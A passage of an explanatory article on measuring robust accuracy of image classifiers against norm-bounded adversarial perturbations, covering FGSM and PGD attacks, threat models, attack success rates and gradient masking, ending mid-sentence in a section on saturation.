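# Robust accuracy under norm-bounded perturbations and gradient masking

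## What is robust accuracy, and what does an attack measure?

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a machine-learning classifier labels correctly under every alteration an adversary could make within a stated size limit. Researchers use it mostly for image classifiers, where a change too small for a person to notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. They can rarely compute it exactly, so they attack the classifier and count the inputs on which the attack fails. The figure they publish therefore depends on the attack as well as the classifier, and it is too high when a weak attack misses harmful alterations. The best-known cause of such errors is gradient masking, in which harmful alterations exist but the slopes that most attacks follow don't lead to them.

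A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels and three colour channels, so each image $x$ consists of 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The network computes one score per class, the logits $z(x)$, and predicts the class $f(x)$ with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and a loss $L(x,y)$ measures how badly those probabilities fit the true label $y$. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the true class.

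An attack holds the network's weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss, whereas training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on fixed images. To decide how to change the image, the attack uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$. For CIFAR-10, this gradient is another list of 3,072 numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as one entry of the image increases.

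An adversarial example is an altered input $x+\delta$ that is close to $x$ and that the classifier mislabels. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label counts as success, while a targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label. The literature mostly uses three norms to measure the size of $\delta$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute change to any single entry, the $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length, and the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes. For $\delta = (0.1, -0.1, 0.1)$, these norms are 0.1, about 0.17 and 0.3 respectively. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest size the attacker may use. The budget and the norm are both part of the threat model, the description of what the attacker may do.

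With $N$ test inputs $x_i$ and true labels $y_i$, robust accuracy is

$$\mathrm{RA}(\epsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\,f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \text{ for every }\delta\text{ with }\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon\,\big],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 if it does not. The words "for every" carry the weight. A single bad $\delta$ costs the classifier the whole input, however rare such a $\delta$ may be. And since $\delta=0$ is always among the allowed perturbations, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, the share of unmodified inputs that the classifier gets right.

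A network can have high clean accuracy and still have a robust accuracy of zero. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0% at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. These images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an attack within this budget can change each value by at most eight levels.

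*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives two measures of worst-case behaviour besides robust accuracy: the average over inputs of the highest loss within the budget, and the average (or median) size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify the input. The second needs no fixed budget. All three are difficult to compute because they require finding a maximum or minimum over a set of perturbations.

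### A case with an exact answer

For a linear classifier, one line of algebra gives the worst perturbation. Suppose a classifier has weights $w=(3,-2,1)$ and a bias of 0, and chooses the first class whenever the score $w\cdot x$ is positive. The input $x=(0.5,\,0.2,\,0.4)$, which belongs to the first class, scores $1.5-0.4+0.4=1.5$.

An adversary with an $\ell_\infty$ budget may move each entry by up to $\epsilon$, independently of the others. To lower the score as far as possible, it should push each entry by the full $\epsilon$ against the sign of its weight, so the first goes down, the second up and the third down. The score then falls by $3\epsilon+2\epsilon+\epsilon=6\epsilon$, where 6 is the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights. In general, the largest shift that an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$ can cause in a linear score is $\epsilon\|w\|_1$.

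At $\epsilon=0.1$, the worst allowed input is $(0.4,\,0.3,\,0.3)$, with a score of 0.9, and the label holds. At $\epsilon=0.3$, it is $(0.2,\,0.5,\,0.1)$, with a score of $-0.3$, and the label flips. The label changes at $\epsilon=0.25$. The result at 0.1 is a proof, because no perturbation of that size can lower the score below 0.9.

Random noise would have made the model look much more robust. If each entry moves up or down by $\epsilon$ with equal probability, the average effect on the score is zero, and only one of the eight sign patterns achieves the full drop of $6\epsilon$. With 3,072 entries, the aligned pattern is practically impossible to hit by chance, but its effect is much larger. If the weights have an average size of 0.01, a budget of 8/255 can shift the score by about 0.96. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this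 growth with dimension central to their explanation of why adversarial examples exist.

### From one gradient step to many

Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), treats a deep network as if it were linear around the input. The gradient plays the part of the weights, and the attack takes one step of full size:

$$x' = x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

For logistic regression, which is a linear model, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) finds the exact worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Its error rose from 1.6% on the original images to 99% on FGSM images at $\epsilon=0.25$. At the same budget, a maxout network, a non-linear model for all ten digits, misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images.

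For a deep network, the step is only an approximation. The most common networks are built from units that output zero or their input, whichever is larger, which makes the whole network piecewise linear. It divides the space of images into regions and follows a different linear formula in each. The sum in the example above would be exact if all the allowed perturbations lay inside one region, but they generally do not. Experiments in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found FGSM images in different regions from the originals, with more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The paper argues that this refutes the linear explanation, which may be right. The FGSM direction can still be useful to an attacker where the linear formula no longer holds, but the resulting perturbation is no longer guaranteed to be the most damaging one allowed.

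That guarantee is also hard to recover in general. *RobustBlack* (2024) notes that computing robust accuracy exactly over such norm balls is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known algorithm handles every case in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. Checking every possible perturbation is infeasible, because seventeen settings for each of 3,072 values on the 8-bit grid make roughly $10^{3780}$ versions of a single image.

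So attacks search. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the usual tool for the purpose. (The name comes from minimization. Here the method climbs the loss.) It begins at a random point $x^0$ within the allowed set around $x$ and then repeats

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t,y))\big).$$

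Each round recomputes the gradient at the current point, takes a step of size $\alpha$, usually much smaller than $\epsilon$, and applies the projection $\Pi$. The projection moves any point outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, it clips each entry's change to at most $\epsilon$ in either direction. For the $\ell_2$ norm, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to unit length, and the projection shrinks any perturbation longer than $\epsilon$ to length $\epsilon$. A separate clipping step keeps the values between 0 and 1 so the result is still an image.

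Why the random start? Consider a classifier with a single input $u$, where the adversary may choose any $u$ between $-1$ and 1, the unmodified input is $u=0$, and the label is correct while the score

$$s(u)=1+0.5u-4\max(0,\;u-0.5)$$

stays positive. At $u=0$ the score rises with $u$, so the gradient tells an attacker to go down. FGSM lands on $u=-1$, where the score is 0.5, and fails. PGD from $u=0$ ends at the same place, and a thousand more steps would leave it there. But at $u=1$ the score is $-0.5$. The input is not robust, and an attack finds this out only if it starts above $u=0.5$, where the slope points the other way. A uniformly random start does so one time in four. Ten independent starts would all miss about 6% of the time.

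Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many distinct local maxima with very similar losses and no extreme outliers, both on ordinary networks and on networks trained to resist the attack. They conjectured that no other method using only gradients would find much higher maxima, but conceded that isolated, much higher ones could exist where such methods don't reach. These results are good evidence that PGD is a strong attack on the networks they studied, but don't by themselves show that it is strong against a defense that changes how the gradients behave.

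Robust accuracy depends only on whether the label changes, but PGD cannot optimize this directly because the indicator is flat almost everywhere and gives no useful gradient. PGD increases the loss instead, and a higher loss does not always mean a wrong label. For example, a ten-class network that gives the true class a probability of 0.3 and spreads the rest evenly classifies the image correctly with a cross-entropy of 1.20. If it gives the true class 0.45 and one wrong class 0.55, it misclassifies the image with a loss of only 0.80. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that some published evaluations used loss functions that were such poor proxies for attack success that even a perfect optimizer could have failed with them.

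### What success and failure establish

A successful attack is easy to verify by measuring the size of the perturbation, running the classifier on the altered input, and comparing the predicted label with the true one. If the perturbation is within the budget and the label is wrong, this proves that the classifier is not robust at that input. The proof holds whether the attacker found the perturbation through exact gradients, bad gradients or luck.

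A failed attack does not show whether an input is robust, because the search may have stopped too early, started in the wrong place or followed a misleading signal. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) notes that one working attack is enough to show that a defense can be bypassed, while the defender has to show that no attack can work.

The share of inputs on which all attacks so far have failed is the empirical robust accuracy. For a deterministic classifier it can only be too high, never too low. (If a classifier draws random numbers at test time, a single wrong answer may be a fluke of one draw, and the count needs more care.) The opposite bound comes from proofs. For some networks a researcher can show mathematically, as in the linear example at $\epsilon=0.1$, that no allowed perturbation changes the label of a given input, and the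 share of inputs with such a proof is the certified accuracy. On the same test inputs and under the same threat model,

$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{empirical robust accuracy}.$$

An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and robust accuracy cannot be below zero, so the 0% that Salvatore and colleagues report is exact. Higher scores are less certain. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on FGSM images, its error on such images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The resulting accuracy of 82.1% is a valid upper bound, but the attack took only one gradient step per image, so the true robust accuracy could be much lower. Carlini and colleagues advise against ever using FGSM as the only attack, since many defenses resist it almost perfectly and its inventors never meant it as a strong test.

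### Combining attacks input by input

Evaluations usually run several attacks, and empirical robust accuracy should count only the images that survive all of them. Suppose a classifier labels ten unmodified images correctly. Attack A breaks images 1 to 5 and attack B breaks images 4 to 8. A table with one column per attack would show 50% accuracy for each, but only images 9 and 10 survive both, so the empirical robust accuracy is 20%. If someone then proves image 9 robust, the certified accuracy is 10%, and the true robust accuracy is either 10% or 20%, depending on whether image 10 is robust.

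The rule is to take the worst result for each input, then average over inputs. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, called this attack bundling and built it into CleverHans, a software library for testing models against attacks. He also showed that the usual practice of reporting only the strongest single attack can badly understate the error. If each of $n$ attacks breaks a different one of $n$ images, the model's error rate under the strongest attack is $1/n$, while the attacks together break every image. The reported error therefore tends to zero as $n$ grows, although the true error stays at 100%.

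That example is constructed to be extreme. Carlini and colleagues remark that, in practice, the strongest single attack often comes very close to the per-input worst case. They still recommend the per-input figure, partly because it prevents confusion when one defense is "more robust" against attack X and another against attack Y. The same rule applies to repeated random starts of PGD, where an input counts as broken if any start succeeds.

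Goodfellow acknowledges that in some settings a real attacker cannot try everything and keep the best result, for instance when the attacker cannot query the model. An attacker with a private copy of the model can rehearse on it and submit only the perturbation that worked. Even a perfect copy may not be enough if the attacker does not know the input ahead of time and has little time to alter it. However, robust accuracy as defined above depends on whether a harmful perturbation exists, regardless of how hard it is to find.

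### Attack success rate

Many papers report an attack success rate in place of robust accuracy, or next to it, and the conversion depends on the denominator. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) measures accuracy under attack over all test inputs but the success of an untargeted attack only over those that the model classified correctly to begin with. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) uses the same pair of definitions. Under this convention

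$$\text{empirical robust accuracy}=\text{clean accuracy}\times(1-\text{attack success rate}),$$

and the success rate is simply one minus robust accuracy only if clean accuracy is 100%, as *RobustBlack* points out. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) divides by all samples instead.

If a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and an attack flips 45 of those, robust accuracy under that attack is 45%. The attack's success rate is 50% over the correctly classified images and 45% over all images, or 55% over all images if the ten that were already misclassified also count as successes. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether an adversarial example must start from a correctly classified input.

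Robust accuracy and attack success rate can rank models differently. Suppose one model has 95% clean and 50% robust accuracy, and another has 80% clean and 48% robust accuracy. The first has higher robust accuracy, but the attack succeeds on 47% of the inputs it classifies correctly without an attack, compared with 40% for the second.

The success rate of a targeted attack is an even less direct measure of robust accuracy, because an attack that aims for "airplane" and produces "ship" counts as a failure even though the label is wrong. A low targeted success rate is therefore compatible with a robust accuracy of zero. Athalye and colleagues used targeted attacks on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with many closely related classes, reasoning that making a model confuse a German shepherd with a Doberman is not very meaningful. They reported model accuracy alongside the success rate.

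## How does robust accuracy depend on the threat model?

Every robust accuracy figure belongs to a threat model, and a classifier that looks strong under one can fail completely under another. Carlini and colleagues divide a threat model into the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge. One rule covers much of what follows. If attacker B can do everything that attacker A can do and more, robust accuracy against B can't be higher than against A, because B can break every input that A can. If each attacker has an option that the other lacks, the two numbers can come out in either order. (The rule concerns true robust accuracy. Measured figures can violate it when one of the attacks is weak.)

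### Budget and norm

Robust accuracy can only fall or stay level as the perturbation budget grows, because a larger budget still allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. The CIFAR-10 defense of Mądry and colleagues uses adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples generated against it during training. Athalye and colleagues report that this defense has an accuracy of 47% at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031 and over 70% at 0.015.

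A budget also needs units, because some papers scale pixel values from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 255. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05 on the first scale is the same as 12.75 on the second. Athalye and colleagues normalize $\ell_2$ distances by the number of pixels, so their $\ell_2$ budget of 0.005 is on a different scale from the 0.5 that is common for CIFAR-10.

The usual CIFAR-10 budgets are 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and 0.5 in the $\ell_2$ norm. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker who moves all 3,072 values by the full amount produces a perturbation whose $\ell_2$ length, before clipping to the valid pixel range, is

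$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072}\approx 1.74,$$

or about 3.5 times the $\ell_2$ budget. Even uniform random noise within the $\ell_\infty$ budget has a typical $\ell_2$ length of about 1.0. An $\ell_2$ attacker who changes every value equally can move each by only about 2.3/255, and one who wants to use the full 8/255 can afford it on 254 values, about 8% of the image.

Neither the $\ell_\infty$ attacker's set of perturbations nor the $\ell_2$ attacker's contains the other, so neither attacker is strictly stronger. The $\ell_2$ attacker can use its whole budget on one value and change it by 0.5, half the range from black to full brightness, while the $\ell_\infty$ attacker can change it by only 8/255.

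A linear classifier shows how much the choice of norm can matter. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$ can shift its score by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, as in the earlier example. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the best perturbation is parallel to the weight vector and shifts the score by $\epsilon\|w\|_2$. If all 3,072 weights have the same size, an $\ell_\infty$ attacker with a budget of 8/255 moves the score about 3.5 times as far as an $\ell_2$ attacker with a budget of 0.5. If only one weight is nonzero, the $\ell_2$ attacker moves the score about 16 times as far as the $\ell_\infty$ attacker. The ranking of two such classifiers can reverse when the norm changes, so a reader can't conclude that a model with 70% robust accuracy under one budget is more robust than a model with 50% under the other.

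### Does robustness in one norm carry over to others?

Athalye and colleagues remark that training only on $\ell_\infty$ adversarial examples gives limited robustness under other distance measures. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a larger scale, running nine types of attack at 20 strengths each against 16 defended CIFAR-10 models, for a total of 2,880 evaluations. Three of the types were $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, and the others included colour shifts, small displacements of pixels, elastic distortions and changes to an image's JPEG compression.

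Because raw accuracies would be hard to compare across such different attacks, Dai and colleagues divided each model's accuracy under an attack by that of a small network they had trained against that attack, then multiplied by 100. The best average score was 67.76, for a model trained on all three norms together. A model trained only on $\ell_2$ perturbations of 0.5, with a million extra synthetic images, came second with 65.44. So a good deal of robustness carries over to other attacks on average, although the averages include the mildest setting of every attack.

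When Dai and colleagues scored each model by its lowest ratio over the 180 attacks, the best score was only 3.30. Since the reference network can't exceed 100% accuracy, the best model's accuracy was at most 3.3% on at least one attack, below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. Accuracy can fall below chance because the attack steers the model away from the right answer. It would be no higher if the worst attack were chosen separately for each image.

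Defenses did worst against attacks that displace pixels. The best score on elastic distortions, averaged over attack strengths, was 38.48. Dai and colleagues also tracked networks as they trained against attacks bounded by a perceptual distance measure. They found that the average score rose with more training, while the worst-case score fell because of elastic distortions. Better results on the attacks a developer trains for can thus come with worse results on others.

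*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) claims a gap of 23.5 percentage points between the average and worst-case robustness of leading models across several norms and other kinds of perturbation. The direction is plausible, but the figure adds little to Dai and colleagues' measurements, which are better evidence. It comes from a single-author preprint that also gives the 16 × 9 × 20 design of MultiRobustBench as 180 configurations instead of 2,880.

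### What the attacker wants and knows

Robust accuracy assumes an untargeted attacker, and the figure can be much higher if the attacker needs one particular wrong label. Suppose that for every image in a ten-class test set, an attacker can reach exactly one wrong class within the budget. Robust accuracy is then 0%, but an attacker who must aim for a randomly chosen wrong class will fail on about 89% of the images. Sometimes only one direction of error matters. In malware detection, an example from Carlini and colleagues, a defender may care about malicious programs that pass as harmless but not about harmless programs flagged as malicious.

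The standard assumption is that a white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the defense. Carlini and colleagues base this on Kerckhoffs' principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except a small secret, such as a key, becomes public. They allow a defense to keep a secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't extract it through queries. A fixed random vector added to the network's output fails the second condition, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

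Randomness drawn fresh for every input can meet both conditions. Athalye and colleagues accordingly let their attacker know the distribution of the random numbers but not the draw. Consider a defense that flips a coin to choose between two networks. One perturbation fools only the first network, another fools only the second, and none fools both. An attacker who sees the coin always wins, and one who has to commit beforehand wins half the time. In general, with $r$ for the random draw and $f_r$ for the classifier it produces,

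$$\mathbb{E}_r\Big[\min_{\delta}\,\mathbf{1}\big[f_r(x+\delta)=y\big]\Big]\;\le\;\min_{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}_r\Big[\mathbf{1}\big[f_r(x+\delta)=y\big]\Big].$$

The left side is the accuracy on one input when the attacker sees the draw before attacking, and the right side is the accuracy when the attacker does not see it. In the coin example, the left side is 0 and the right side is 0.5. The right side is the fair measure if the draw is secret, but a paper has to state which accuracy it reports.

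### Queries and computation

Many classifiers run on a company's servers, where outsiders can only send inputs and read the outputs. Some services return a probability for every class. An attacker can then send slightly different versions of an image and use the changes in probability to estimate the gradient, or try random changes and keep those that make misclassification more likely.

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, designed a defense against attackers who query a classifier and use the probabilities it returns. Their wrapper alters these probabilities, without changing the classifier or its top label, so that the direction an attacker infers from them deviates from the one that would help the attack. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries per image, the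 defense reduced the success rate of Square Attack, a random search that perturbs square patches, from 99.38% to 30.71%.

The wrapper doesn't change white-box robust accuracy. It leaves the label of every image unchanged, so every adversarial example for the bare classifier still works. Label-only attacks often need more queries than attacks that use probabilities, but the wrapper doesn't increase the number they need, because they get the same labels with or without it.

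The result can still be useful if the claim stays within its threat model. Carlini and colleagues ask critics to stay within it too, because an attack outside the stated threat model may show that a defense has little practical value but doesn't refute the claim made for it. Within the stated threat model, the main weakness of Javeri and colleagues' evidence is the test against attackers who know about the defense. On an ImageNet model, their two adapted versions of Square Attack succeeded on 24.04% and 30.12% of images, while the ordinary $\ell_\infty$ version had succeeded on 33.83%. If the settings match, the adaptations made the attack weaker. One of them averages ten outputs to cancel out randomness, but the wrapper isn't random, so averaging can't help.

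A threat model can reasonably limit queries, because the server can count and refuse them, but usually not computation. A white-box attacker works on a private copy of the model, so the defender can't cap computation and the attacker can run the attack for longer. "Robust to 20 steps of PGD" describes the result of one run of one attack. If the attack finds an adversarial example at step 500, the input isn't robust. Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 steps, as many as the attack needed to converge.

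Such caps are also small next to the computation defenders use. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained their best CIFAR-10 network on 500 million images with ten attack steps per image, or roughly five billion steps. An attacker who runs 10,000 steps on one test image uses about 1/500,000 of that. Cryptographers also assume that attackers have limited computation, but they choose problems for which the known attacks would take far longer than anyone could wait, whereas an attacker can feasibly run 2,000 steps instead of 20. When an attacker does face a real deadline, as in altering a live signal, the threat model should state the time and hardware available.

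### Random noise in place of an adversary

Some researchers measure how often a classifier stays correct under random rather than adversarial perturbations. The probabilistic robustness of an input $x$ with label $y$ is the probability that $f(x+\delta)=y$ when $\delta$ comes from a stated noise distribution. If only one perturbation among billions causes an error, the input's probabilistic robustness is close to 1, but the input still counts as a failure for robust accuracy.

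*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured both quantities on many networks. The table gives its CIFAR-10 results, in percent, for three versions of ResNet-18, a common image network. The noise is uniform within the given $\ell_\infty$ radius, and AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Noise, radius 0.03 | Noise, radius 0.12 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
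| Ordinary | 94.85 | 97.64 | 47.07 | 0.0 |
| On uniform noise | 94.17 | 99.12 | 70.48 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83 | 99.63 | 94.85 | 46.34 |

The ordinary network almost always withstands noise of radius 0.03, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is zero. Training it on noise makes it more resistant to noise but does not raise its accuracy under AutoAttack.

Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that adversarial training improves resistance to noise "for free" depends on which images are counted. Their noise columns cover only images that the network classifies correctly before noise is added, while the AutoAttack column covers all test images. Multiplying the noise scores by clean accuracy gives accuracy over all test images. At radius 0.03, this is about 92.6% for the ordinary network and 83.5% for the adversarially trained one, so ordinary training is better for a user who faces only mild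 noise. At radius 0.12, the figures are 44.6% and 79.5%, so adversarial training is much better.

The appropriate measure depends on where the perturbations come from. Zhang and colleagues argue that many applications only need the risk of failure to stay below some threshold. This is reasonable for sensor noise, but an attacker doesn't choose perturbations at random. Random testing is also poor at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure.

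### Does the perturbed image still deserve its label?

Robust accuracy uses the original label $y$ for every perturbed image. This assumes that no perturbation within the budget turns, for example, a picture of a horse into a picture of something else. If one does, the classifier can only get a perfect score by giving an answer that people would call wrong.

Bartoldson and colleagues checked the assumption at 8/255. Their best network had an accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, so it misclassified 2,629 perturbed images. Three people and GPT-4, a language model that can also read images, labelled those images and marked each answer as high or low confidence. The three people then labelled the unperturbed versions. Their average accuracy was 25% lower on the perturbed images than on the unperturbed ones.

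Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly or if one did so with high confidence. They called the remaining 727 invalid. In 39% of these, the network and a majority of the people chose the same wrong class. Average human accuracy was about 64% on the 2,629 difficult images, and would be 90.46% on the whole perturbed test set if people labelled the other 7,371 correctly.

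This is good evidence that perturbations of size 8/255 don't always preserve the class on such small images, but weaker evidence for any exact ceiling. All three participants belonged to the research team. They also missed some clean versions of the 727 images, so some images may have been hard to recognize before the attack. The perturbations were designed to fool the network, so 90.46% is not a human robust accuracy as defined. Perturbations designed to fool people could cause more errors. The finding may also be specific to robust networks. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial images made using ordinary networks fooled people only when they had little time to look.

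One proposed correction is to remove from the benchmark any invalid images, meaning those in which the perturbation has made the object unrecognizable. This raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. The corrected score is probably too high, because a different perturbation of a removed image, within the same budget, might fool the network and leave the object recognizable.

### Are norm balls realistic?

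Even a perturbation budget large enough to change an image's true label can exclude most of what a real attacker would do. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) objected in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that papers on defenses mostly studied "abstract, toy games" with no connection to a specific security concern. One of their examples is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to evade software that recognizes copyrighted video. The pirate can crop the picture, add a border or film a television screen. Viewers will accept these visible changes, so a limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel value is irrelevant to the problem.

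Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they may submit. The most restricted attackers may make only changes that a person can't detect. Less restricted ones may make any change that preserves the content. Others may choose their own input if it looks unsuspicious or carries a required payload such as working malware, and some face no restriction at all. Robust accuracy under a norm budget assumes an attacker near the restricted end, who is given a random test image to alter.

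An attacker who can choose the starting image may not need to perturb it. Bartoldson and colleagues' network has a clean accuracy of 93.68%, so an attacker who can choose among ten random test images has about a 48% chance of finding one that the network already misclassifies. Improving robust accuracy would not help against this attacker unless clean accuracy also rose. Gilmer and colleagues ask anyone who studies a set of rules for attackers for security reasons to give at least one realistic case in which those rules apply.

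Carlini and colleagues concede most of this. (Ian Goodfellow is an author of both papers.) They call norm-bounded threat models "highly limited" and agree that robustness within a norm ball doesn't imply robustness to more realistic attacks. They defend the practice by arguing that a norm and a budget make a claim precise enough for others to refute, and that a model that fails this test will almost certainly fail a more realistic one.

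The second part follows from the rule at the start of this section if the realistic attacker can also make every small change within the ball. Someone who uploads an image file usually can, so a model that fails at 8/255 will usually fail against them too, however artificial the test. Passing is much less reassuring, as the elastic distortions in MultiRobustBench show. A failure is weaker evidence when the attacker can't set the input values freely. The pirate who films a television screen can't choose the level of each pixel, and a malware author has to keep the program working, so they may be unable to produce the perturbation that defeated the classifier in the test.

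## How does gradient masking arise?

Gradient masking can make an attack miss adversarial examples, even within a fixed threat model. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced the term in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) for defenses that leave a model without useful gradients. Their example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the label of the most similar stored image. Its output stays constant until a different stored image becomes the closest, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, although a small step across a boundary still changes the label.

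Papernot and colleagues argued that a defender can hide the directions in which a model is sensitive without removing them. To show this, they trained a substitute, a second network that imitates the target's labels, and applied perturbations computed on the substitute to the target. They had trained one target on FGSM images with a budget of 0.15. At an attack budget of 0.3, FGSM succeeded on 10.12% of images when computed on that target and on 38.54% when computed on the substitute, so the direct attack had missed adversarial examples that the substitute attack found. Anyone who has the target's weights can also train a substitute, so the best white-box attack is at least as strong as the substitute attack.

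When they trained the target with a budget of 0.3 instead, the two success rates at that budget were 0.91% and 1.31%. They concluded that training on larger perturbations gives real robustness rather than masking. The evidence is weak because both attacks took only one step, and later work found that training against one-step attacks can itself cause masking.

A small gradient is not in itself a sign of masking. If a score $s$ varies continuously with the image, an $\ell_\infty$ attacker can change it by at most

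$$|s(x+\delta)-s(x)|\;\le\;\epsilon\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\|\nabla s(x')\|_1,$$

so a model whose gradient stays small enough throughout the allowed set really is robust. In a masked model the gradient is small or misleading at the points that the attack visits, while elsewhere in the set the score changes steeply or jumps.

### Gradients spoiled by design

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that necessarily results from a defense's design, whether or not the designer intended it. They describe three forms: shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients. A network can also acquire masking during training, even when none of its components inherently disrupts gradients.

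A gradient is shattered if it doesn't exist or is incorrect, and rounding is the simplest cause. Suppose the earlier linear classifier with weights $(3,-2,1)$ first rounds every entry of the input to the nearest tenth. The input $(0.5,\,0.2,\,0.4)$ passes through unchanged and scores 1.5. Moving the first entry to 0.51 has no effect because 0.51 rounds back to 0.5, and the same is true of small changes to the other entries, so the gradient is zero. FGSM multiplies the budget by the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, and returns the original input. PGD with a random start stays at its starting point because the gradient is zero there too.

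The input $(0.2,\,0.5,\,0.1)$, at a distance of 0.3, still scores $-0.3$, so it is still adversarial. Rounding adds no robustness in this example, because the label flips once the budget exceeds 0.25 with or without rounding.

Thermometer encoding, a published defense, has the same effect on gradients. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, as does almost every other value between 0.6 and 0.7. Its designers wanted to break the nearly linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples, but Athalye and colleagues found that it shattered the gradients instead.

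Athalye and colleagues also call the gradients of some differentiable defenses shattered, if following the gradient doesn't lead to the highest loss overall. This makes shattered gradients hard to distinguish from masking that a network learns. The earlier one-input classifier, whose slope at $u=0$ leads away from the error at $u=1$, could be an example of either, depending on whether a designer or the training process created the bend.

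Stochastic gradients come from defenses that draw random numbers at test time. One such defense enlarges a 299-pixel-wide image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels and places it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame padded with zeros. The sizes and positions give 12,528 combinations. The gradient is correct for the combination drawn, but the attacker needs a perturbation that works for the next draw.

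Suppose a randomized linear classifier has 3,072 weights whose averages over many draws are all the same size, and each weight in a single draw has a 55% chance of having the same sign as its average. An attacker who steps against the signs of one draw moves about 55% of the entries in the direction that lowers the average score and 45% in the direction that raises it. The average score therefore falls by only about 10% of the most that the budget allows. The same perturbation is far more effective on the draw that the attacker used, because every sign is right for that draw. Averaging the gradient over many draws recovers the direction that lowers the average score.

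A single defense can mask gradients in more than one way. Stochastic activation pruning randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero, and is more likely to keep the large ones. To attack it, Athalye and colleagues had to handle both the randomness and exploding gradients, which arose because the computation divided by numbers very close to zero.

Vanishing and exploding gradients mostly arise in defenses that run a network many times in a row, feeding each output into the next run. PixelDefend, for instance, uses a generative model to move an image towards a more probable one before classifying it. By the chain rule, the gradient of such a computation is a product with one factor per step. For a chain of 3,072 steps, one for each value in a CIFAR-10 image, factors of 0.9 give a product of about $10^{-141}$, and factors of 1.1 give about $10^{127}$. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic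 can hold positive numbers from about $1.4\times10^{-45}$ to $3.4\times10^{38}$, so the computed gradient is zero in one case and infinite in the other. (In a real network the factors are matrices, but the growth or decay is similar.)

An $\ell_\infty$ attack uses only the signs of the gradient, so a small gradient alone wouldn't stop it. Entries of $10^{-30}$ work as well as entries of 1 if their signs are right. The attack fails when the numbers leave the range that the computer can store, or when accumulated rounding errors are larger than the gradient.

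### Saturation

A classifier can lose its gradient without any added component if it is too confident. Consider two classes, the true class $y$ and a wrong class $j$, and let $g=z_y-z_j$ be the gap between their logits. The probability of the wrong class and the cross-entropy loss are

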